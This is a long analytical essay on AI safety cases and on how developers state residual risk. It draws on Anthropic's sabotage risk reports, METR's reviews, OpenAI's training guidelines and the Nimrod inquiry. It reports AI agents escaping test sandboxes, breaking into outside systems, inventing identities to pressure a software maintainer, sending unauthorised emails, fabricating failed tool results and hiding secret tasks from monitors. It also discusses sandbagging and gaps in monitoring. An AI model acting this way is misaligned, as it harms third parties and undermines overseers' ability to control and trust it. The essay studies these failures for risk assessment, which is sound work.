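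The safety case in the example assumes that there is no fourth way for a break-in to happen, and that nobody changes the model during the test. Even a small change can matter. When Anthropic checked a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, it found no clear sign of sandbagging, but the model scored modestly higher on measures of deception and self-preservation. The model also played along much more readily with instructions that described it as having already copied its weights out of the company. The scores stayed within the low range of Anthropic's recent models, but a laboratory could not have assumed this from tests of the ordinary version.

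Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the residual risk of 0.09% or spend more on reducing it. In established safety engineering, this person is the "risk owner". The head of the evaluation team would be a poor choice, because that person wants the results. A director with the power to cancel the test could accept the risk in writing for one week's work with the stated model and staff. The team would need a new signature for a second week.

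### From reactors to AI models

Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and regulations from 1992 required offshore operators to produce safety cases. The Ministry of Defence also adopted them for military equipment. Under this system, the operator, who knows the plant best, has to argue that it is safe. The regulator looks for faults in the argument rather than trying to write a detailed rule for every plant.

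AI researchers took up the idea in 2024. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, described four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing one, that control measures would prevent it, or that the system would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers it has come to trust. In 2025, Clymer and other colleagues published the uplift model, which applied the method to misuse.

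In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues argued that companies and governments could use safety cases to make decisions about the most capable models, but acknowledged that it was still unclear what such a document would look like. The UK AI Security Institute made this a research topic that year, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches for safety cases.

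### Anthropic's case that sabotage is unlikely

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a full-length argument about the risk of sabotage by real AI models, mainly Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The researchers judged this risk to be very low, but not completely negligible. They knew of no other leading developer that had published anything similar.

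The authors called the document a "risk report" because it describes the existing level of risk and does not argue that the risk met a level set in advance. It has a claim, an argument and evidence, but no acceptance criterion like the 0.1% in the example, so a reader can agree with the whole analysis and still not know whether the risk was low enough.

In February 2026 the company repeated the exercise for a newer model in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It again judged the risk "very low but not negligible", a rating that it supports with four claims:

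1. Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. The company's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm while Anthropic monitors it.

The claim about training relies heavily on experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5. People had used it very widely without reporting signs of dangerous goals, and Anthropic trained the new model in a similar way. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 rate, from 0 to 100, how much each training task might encourage a model to seek power, and the highest score was 18. A model's ratings of its successor's training are weak evidence, and Anthropic presents these scores only as an attempt to quantify its researchers' intuition.

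In the tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission, collected login credentials too aggressively or made up the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic explains most of this as overeagerness to finish the assigned task, which would not give the model a reason to hide anything. Anthropic is less confident about rare situations it never tested, and assumes that some of them could trigger dangerous behaviour.

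Anthropic tested how well the model could hide its actions by telling it to complete a secret task while appearing to do only its ordinary work. The model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. At that rate, a plan that needed ten successes in a row would almost certainly fail, but one that needed a single success would have an 18% chance. Anthropic calls the test limited evidence, partly because there are no human results to compare it with.

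Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had made to misbehave. An automated audit identified seven of ten models with planted quirks. One of the three it missed quietly underperformed at research, one of the behaviours that worry Anthropic most. All of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6.

To test the claim about secret reasoning, Anthropic measured how well the model solves mathematics problems without writing out steps. Opus 4.6 could solve about half of the problems that take a person around three minutes, so it would probably have to write down any complicated plan, and a monitor could then read it. But the monitoring has gaps. For more than 90% of employees, another model checks at least a tenth of the code changes and commands that Claude makes in the company's main coding tool. Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors end to end, and it had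 no monitoring aimed at sabotage by the model when outside customers use it.

The company then applied these findings to eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. The table gives its ratings of how much the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals and the available monitoring reduce each risk.

| Form of sabotage | Harmful actions required | Lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
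| Deliberately doing poor safety research | Frequent and simple | Strong | Weak |
| Tampering with selected safety research | Rare and complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting hidden weaknesses in code | Rare and complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderately frequent and complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself out and operating alone | Rare and complex | Moderate | Moderate |
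| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Moderately frequent, very complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

The support is weakest for a model that runs unmonitored inside Anthropic, because the company rates no protection against it as better than moderate. The table also shows that the case against all eight forms of sabotage relies on the tests for dangerous goals, and it would be weaker for every form if those tests missed something important.

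Anthropic lists conditions that would cast doubt on its conclusion, so its staff and outside reviewers know when to stop relying on the argument. These include a score above 60% on the secret-task test, and the use of a model in a dangerous setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. Another is training a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

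The company-wide report from the same month covers sabotage and three other risks. Anthropic again rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and it gave the same rating to the risk that a model helps someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk from new kinds of these weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from automated research "very low". Anthropic planned to publish such a report every three to six months, and the next one followed in August.

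### What METR found

The evaluation non-profit METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. But it found problems with the reasoning in multiple places, and considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the tests for dangerous goals were. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised some tests and behaved better in them. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR recommended deeper investigation of test recognition and of reasoning that conceals misbehaviour.

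To guard against the model recognising tests, Anthropic ran most of its important tests both normally and while suppressing patterns in the model's internal activity that might lead it to think it was being tested. Anthropic also studied records of real use. These steps make it less likely that the model fooled every test, but METR's examples of missed behaviour suggest the tests still had gaps.

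METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic released the model before publishing the report, so this evidence did not exist when it decided to release it. A few weeks of good behaviour also can't rule out that a model is delaying sabotage. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model could behave well for months to avoid getting caught, though it thinks current models are very unlikely to do this.

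METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in the company-wide report. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up research so much that power shifts suddenly between countries or humans lose control of AI systems. It judged the risk very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in any important field. METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it.

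Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought it could. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the survey and the lack of detail in the possible answers. In its own research, METR had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

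METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The survey provides slight evidence of this, since the median employee estimated that the model had increased their productivity by 100%. Some of Anthropic's other evidence was not reassuring either. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, where Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6.

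### How a conclusion can be likely true and badly supported

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

A survey in which every employee answers "no" when asked whether a model can automate research is weak evidence if they would probably all answer "no" even if it could. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that the model can automate research. If all employees would answer "no" 99% of the time when it can't and 90% of the time when it can, the survey lowers the reviewer's suspicion only to about 9%.

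Now suppose that outside testers also find that the model fails. If they would get this result 95% of the time when the model can't automate research, but only 10% of the time when it can, the probability that it can falls to about 1%. The conclusion that it can't is then well supported, but almost entirely by the outside tests, because without the survey the figure would be only slightly above 1%.

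The survey's weakness matters because a developer will probably use the same method again. If a later model could automate research, everyone in a similar survey would probably still answer "no", and the developer would again rate the risk "very low". A regulator that checked only whether the February rating was correct would have no reason to ask for a better method.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

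An AI agent can do harm during training, before anyone decides whether to release it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and gave initial guidelines for what they should include.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part. Developers should check that their training tasks do not reward cheating. They should track how often a model recognises a test, and set levels at which they would stop. They should not give automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide its intentions. They should also store records of an agent's actions where nobody can alter them, so investigators can trust them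 after an incident.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The research leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company should consider this in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

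Giving several people a veto makes it harder for one enthusiastic manager to push a run through. But all of these reviewers work for OpenAI and would lose something from a delay. Linking incidents to performance reviews could also tempt a manager to describe a serious incident as minor, unless the company rewards prompt reporting as well. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that passed this review would need separate arguments that employees and customers could use it safely.

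On 1 December the Greek outlet InfoCom reported a broader proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass an agreed limit on capability. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. The proposal would add much less to the September guidelines if each company judged its own demonstrations than if an independent regulator judged them, as in the British system for nuclear plants.

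### The objection to arguing only at deployment

In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. The final tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe. A developer that only tests its finished model is arguing that the model is safe because nobody has found a problem.

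Starting the safety case earlier would give managers more choices. They could change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or reject a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Once a finished model is with the testers, either change could mean starting again.

Developers can reply that an AI model is not much like an engine. Engineers can calculate from a design how much stress a turbine blade will withstand, but nobody can yet calculate from a training plan whether a model will deceive its users, so AI developers have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect methods based on mathematical proof to struggle with such complex systems. A record of decisions made during training would still help, because it would give reviewers a second kind of evidence to compare with the test results.

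The criticism applies only partly to the newer documents. Anthropic's first claim about Opus 4.6 is about how the company trained the model, and the report covers use by employees as well as customers. OpenAI's guidelines apply to training itself.

Feakins and colleagues also want developers to record every step taken to reduce a residual risk, so that the risk owner knows what they are accepting. In one of their examples, a developer uses human feedback to train a model to refuse requests about weapons, then adds further safety training. Some dangerous answers may still get through. Human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. The risk owner has to accept that side effect too, and it would be easy to overlook in a document about weapons.

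### Paper safety and the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

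Many of the people involved already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document like this, which satisfies a requirement without making anything safer.

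Nancy Leveson has argued that when a safety case requires people to show that a system is safe, they tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that safety cases for AI make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

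AI developers face some of the same temptations as the people who worked on the Nimrod. Anthropic and METR both cited earlier use without serious incidents as evidence that a model was safe. Such a record is reasonable as one piece of evidence among several, but Opus 4.6 had a record of only a few weeks, and the Nimrod's fire risk was present throughout its record of about 30 years.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers should read a separate risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A new name would probably achieve little by itself. A reviewer who read the list of open hazards and refused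 approval would have helped the Nimrod's crew.

METR's reviews came closer to this than QinetiQ's did. METR checked the survey closely enough to find one missing answer, and it published its objections even though it agreed with the conclusions. But Opus 4.6 was already public, so METR could not have stopped its release. Reviewers had more influence in the pilot exercise. Bowman and colleagues revised their report several times with METR and an internal team whose job is to challenge Anthropic's safety claims. They say the work led them to rewrite much of their account of what could go wrong, and that Anthropic changed its training to make its models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

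## What an incident shows about a claim that some risk remained

Anthropic's February rating of the risk of sabotage, "very low but not negligible", would have been compatible with either a disastrous act of sabotage in March or decades of good behaviour. An accident can't contradict a bare statement that some risk remains, because the statement doesn't rule accidents out. For an incident to count against a claim about residual risk, the claim has to include a rate, such as one incident in 100 years, or at least an upper bound.

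### Updating on one incident

Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of a serious incident in any year at 1%. A reviewer is 80% confident in that figure, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 20% a year. An incident then happens within a year. It was 20 times as likely under the worse figure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the reviewer's new confidence in the 1% figure:

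(0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.008 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 17%

The reviewer's estimate of the chance of an incident in the following year rises from 4.8% to 16.8%. A year without an incident would have made much less difference, raising confidence in the 1% figure from 80% to 83%. After the incident, the reviewer would need about 14 years without another one to be 80% confident in that figure again.

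The result depends heavily on how confident the reviewer was to begin with.

| Confidence in the 1% figure at the start | After a year without an incident | After a year with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5% |
| 80% | 83% | 17% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 83% |

A laboratory can therefore be right that one incident doesn't disprove its estimate, but only if it already had strong evidence for the estimate. Even a reviewer who was 99% confident in the estimate before the first incident would be only about 20% confident after a second incident in the next year.

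These figures describe the system at the time of the incident. Laboratories normally repair the cause, which lowers the future risk, but they have to show by how much. In the example, a repair that removed three-quarters of the risk would lower the next year's chance to about 4%, only slightly below the 4.8% the reviewer started with.

The laboratory also has to define an incident in advance. Otherwise it can decide afterwards that a break-in doesn't count because a contractor had set up the server, or because nobody lost any money.

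### Three sets of break-ins

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had acted against outsiders during tests of their hacking ability. All three had reduced or switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI relied on network controls to keep its models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, got online and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

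OpenAI could have found the problem earlier. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. Each of those escapes was also a failure of containment, so counting only the attack on Hugging Face would understate the number of failures. If OpenAI had claimed that such failures happen once in 100 years, several failures in a few months would have left almost no doubt that it was wrong.

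Outsiders know less about those earlier months. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe. This is reassuring about OpenAI's products, but a safeguard doesn't lower the risk of research if it is off during that research. OpenAI planned tighter network and access controls across its research systems, regular automated security tests, more monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

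After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had relied on a test environment run by a third party, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in that environment. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations while it investigated.

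Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and continued anyway, according to CyberScoop. Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the open internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Three models are too few to establish that newer models are safer. Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation and found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at "concerning rates". Whenever they did so, they had first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the test is weak evidence of how they would treat a real target.

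AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so it relied on the models to stay within their task. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations online. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

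AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI has since introduced monitoring designed to watch each test as it runs and block actions outside the test's scope. Staff must now justify giving a test internet access, and they check that each task has a permitted solution. In some of the 122 runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to succeed. Agents also misbehaved in some runs without this mistake.

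The incident is strong evidence against the assumption that a model trained to behave well would not deceive strangers unless told to. It is not evidence that AISI's sandbox was weak, because no agent tried to break out of it. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### From incidents to rates

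Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed had led to its three incidents, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. That is about one run in 23,500. AISI's rate was one in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high.

Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour. AISI's exercise was difficult, every agent had open internet access, and more than a third of the runs used Mythos 5. Of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents found them. A developer that used Anthropic's figure to estimate the risk of a test like AISI's would greatly underestimate it.

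Anthropic's count of three incidents was also incomplete. The office of Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a follow-up letter asking the company whether it could now affirm that there were no others (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reported that the first search had missed a batch of transcripts, and that in a fourth incident, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

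The wider search makes a fifth case less likely, but Anthropic could not have relied on victims to report one. Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. If victims notice one intrusion in three, three intrusions have about a 30% chance of producing no complaint.

### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic pays people, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations. This was the most serious gap that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, and it involved no attack by a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and that there were about 133 million exchanges.

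Anthropic had relied on the classifiers and on the vendors' checks. In a common-cause failure, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged, which was needed to notice that the blocking was off. Many vendors could not have screened out someone seeking a known chemical or biological weapon.

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could use another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from contractors hired to red-team the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very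 unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The evidence is weakest for the red-teamers. Asking for dangerous information was part of their job, so a transcript from someone who intended harm might look much like the rest. If staff checked 30 of the 378 transcripts and found nothing, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, by the 95% standard used for clean tests. Anthropic acknowledges that someone with harmful intentions could probably have been hired as a red-teamer.

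A report of "no evidence of misuse" is more reassuring when the search was likely to detect misuse. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that someone misused the access. A clean result lowers that to about 1% if the search would detect misuse 80% of the time, but only to about 4% if it would detect misuse 20% of the time. If Anthropic had deleted the conversations, it could not have searched them and the estimate would have stayed at 5%, but the company could still have truthfully said that it had no evidence of misuse.

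In a smaller incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

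The contractor gap also raises doubts about whether Anthropic's other safeguards are working. A search that finds no misuse can't remove those doubts, because it shows only what people did with this gap. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found several. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. Anthropic had also believed more than once that it had stopped exposing models' written reasoning to the process that grades them, then found that some was still exposed.

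### A failure that monitoring caught

In September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the sandboxing meant to restrict its internet access. Monitoring, another of the company's four layers of safeguards, raised an alert within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run.

The alert is better evidence about OpenAI's new monitoring than the replay of the Hugging Face records, because the September escape was new to the system. The alert also came well within the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August.

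One detected escape is only weak evidence that a monitor has a high detection rate. Suppose a reviewer knows nothing about the monitor and considers every detection rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. One detected escape raises the expected rate from 50% to 67%, and ten in a row would raise it to 92%. Even a long record of success can mislead, because an escape that the monitor misses may never be recorded unless it does visible damage. A laboratory can correct for this by staging escapes, since it then knows how many there were.

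The same event should lower confidence in the sandbox. OpenAI published its plan to harden its research infrastructure in August, and containment failed again the next month. Monitoring also worked only after the agent was outside the sandbox. Fifteen minutes was soon enough in this case, but an agent that intended to do damage might have finished by then.

### Anthropic's revised ratings

Anthropic published its second company-wide Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. This category covers the same eight routes to catastrophe that the company called sabotage in February.

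Anthropic wrote that it had raised the rating because of greater uncertainty, citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, but that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's tests. Some senior staff disagreed with the change, according to Claude's review of the draft, which Anthropic requested and published.

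A company can reasonably raise a risk rating while still thinking its argument supports the lower one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% a year if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't. A company that is 99% sure of the argument should estimate the total risk at about 0.02% a year. If incidents elsewhere reduce its confidence to 90%, the total rises to about 0.11%, more than five times as high, even though nobody has found a specific mistake in the argument.

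Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk that a model helps someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as very low without considering the contractor platforms. Anthropic now says the risk in February was low rather than very low. It changed the rating because it had learned that one of the safeguards in its argument was missing from part of its traffic, not because the models had changed.

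It still rated the risk from new kinds of these weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its clearest tests no longer detect improvements in the models.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that "low" is the least that the evidence supports and would be inclined to say "medium". One of his reasons is that Anthropic's argument depends on noticing misbehaviour, yet the company found the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted a search. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use also has thin coverage in places. For some of that traffic, its more thorough monitor samples only 0.2%. If an agent took 100 harmful steps there and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance that it would see at least one is about 18%, unless another monitor flagged the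 agent first.

He also objects that the category covers intentional harm but not honest mistakes. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the category would exclude the agent that deleted the jobs, although a similar mistake with more important data could do serious damage.

Nobody can settle this disagreement by calculation, because Anthropic has not published a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". Readers can see that the rating went up, but they can't tell whether it went up enough. Anthropic also withheld one incident entirely, so outsiders can't take it into account, although Claude judged it in its review to be among the most informative about how well the models are aligned.

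thezvi nevertheless came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose so many. This is a sound way to update. An incident that someone already expected should change their estimate very little. It also avoids penalising a developer for looking. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and a reader who simply counted disclosed failures would rank Anthropic below a company that had never searched.

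### Did the layers work, or were the estimates too low?

Defenders of layered safeguards can point out that none of these incidents is known to have caused severe harm as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines it. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, Anthropic found no clear misuse by its contractors, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the escape in September. When one safeguard failed, something else usually limited the damage.

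The attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's September escape, Anthropic's four break-ins and AISI's case are a small sample of seven incidents. Even if they were independent and similar to future incidents, seven without severe harm would be compatible with severe harm in up to about 35% of future ones.

Factors outside the laboratories' control also helped limit the damage. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer who refused the malicious code did not work for AISI and did not know they were part of its defences. Another member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. A laboratory can't count on other outsiders to be as careful, so it should give itself little credit for these outcomes when it estimates the strength of its own safeguards.

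A near miss does not prove that a system has a margin of safety, though people often treat it as proof. Before the *Challenger* disaster, hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights. Managers were reassured because those shuttles had come back, although the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. AISI avoided this mistake by declaring a serious incident rather than treating the maintainer's refusal as a success. It also began checking past tests for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

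Near misses are more common than accidents, so a laboratory can learn from them sooner. Suppose there is about one serious accident for every ten near misses. A laboratory that has five near misses in a year should then expect about one serious accident every two years, even if it has never had one. If it had been claiming a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, its estimate was far too low.

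The two readings of 2026 are therefore compatible. Suppose a laboratory expected its sandbox to fail once in ten years and its other safeguards to miss a tenth of those failures. It would then expect one serious accident in 100 years. If it finds that the sandbox actually fails twice a year, it should expect a serious accident every five years, even if the other safeguards work exactly as well as it claimed. Those safeguards have prevented nine-tenths of the harm, but the original estimate of the risk was still 20 times too low.

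## How researchers and institutions state the remaining risk

Developers usually describe the remaining risk in words, few of which they have publicly defined. A laboratory can find out that its estimate was 20 times too low only if it wrote the estimate down as a number.

### Five common phrases

| Phrase | Where it appears | What the author commits to | Published definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very low but not negligible" | Anthropic's risk reports | The risk is above zero and below "low" | None |
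| "Low" | Anthropic's August 2026 rating for misalignment | The risk is above "very low" | None |
| "Cannot rule out" | OpenAI's statements about dangerous capabilities | The tests did not exclude the capability | None, unless the author names a result that would have excluded it |
| "Sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's leaders judge the safeguards adequate | A procedure, but no level of risk |
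| "Significantly limit" | General descriptions of safeguards | The risk has fallen | None |

In February 2026 Anthropic used both "very low" and "very low but not negligible" without making clear whether "very low" alone meant a lower risk. Below its table of ratings, it described all four catastrophic risks as "low".

Anthropic was more specific about severity. As an example of the sabotage that worries it most, it described actions that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. It gave no comparable figure for how likely such sabotage is, so "low risk" could mean a tiny chance of enormous harm or a larger chance of lesser harm.

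In the full text of its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) explained that its staff did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but the company could still publish the range of their estimates. If five experts gave answers between 0.01% and 2%, readers would learn roughly how large the risk might be and how much the experts disagreed.

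Undefined ratings also change as people repeat them. Bowman and colleagues called the risk in the pilot "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed, but its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" later on. When Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported it as "low, but not negligible". Six months later Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Axios reported the increase, but people who had read only the news reports would have seen the word "low" both times.

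The same label can also cover different amounts of risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than that from previous models.

A developer can say it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability whether it thinks the chance that the capability is present is 1% or 60%, because the phrase describes only the evidence. A developer with poor tests can rule out very little, however harmless its model is. The phrase is still useful if the developer then acts as though the capability were present, as OpenAI has done. It is more informative if the developer said beforehand which result would rule the capability out, as Anthropic did when it set a threshold score of 0.6 on its research tasks.

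Statements that use "sufficiently minimize" cover fewer harms than they might seem to. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this standard to three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed nuclear and radiological risks in a research category because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and it handles persuasion under other policies. OpenAI could therefore meet the standard without assessing those risks in the same way.

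Another problem with "significantly" is that scientists also use it for an effect that chance alone would rarely produce. Suppose a developer sends 100,000 harmful requests to a model with a safeguard and 100,000 to the same model without it. If the share of requests the model answers is 5% without the safeguard and 4.7% with it, the reduction is statistically significant, but the safeguard has stopped only about one harmful answer in 17.

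Developers can also change a definition between reports, so comparing two reports' conclusions requires comparing their definitions too. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web. It now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. thezvi worries that the new wording considers only one way a model could help.

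### How readers interpret words for probability

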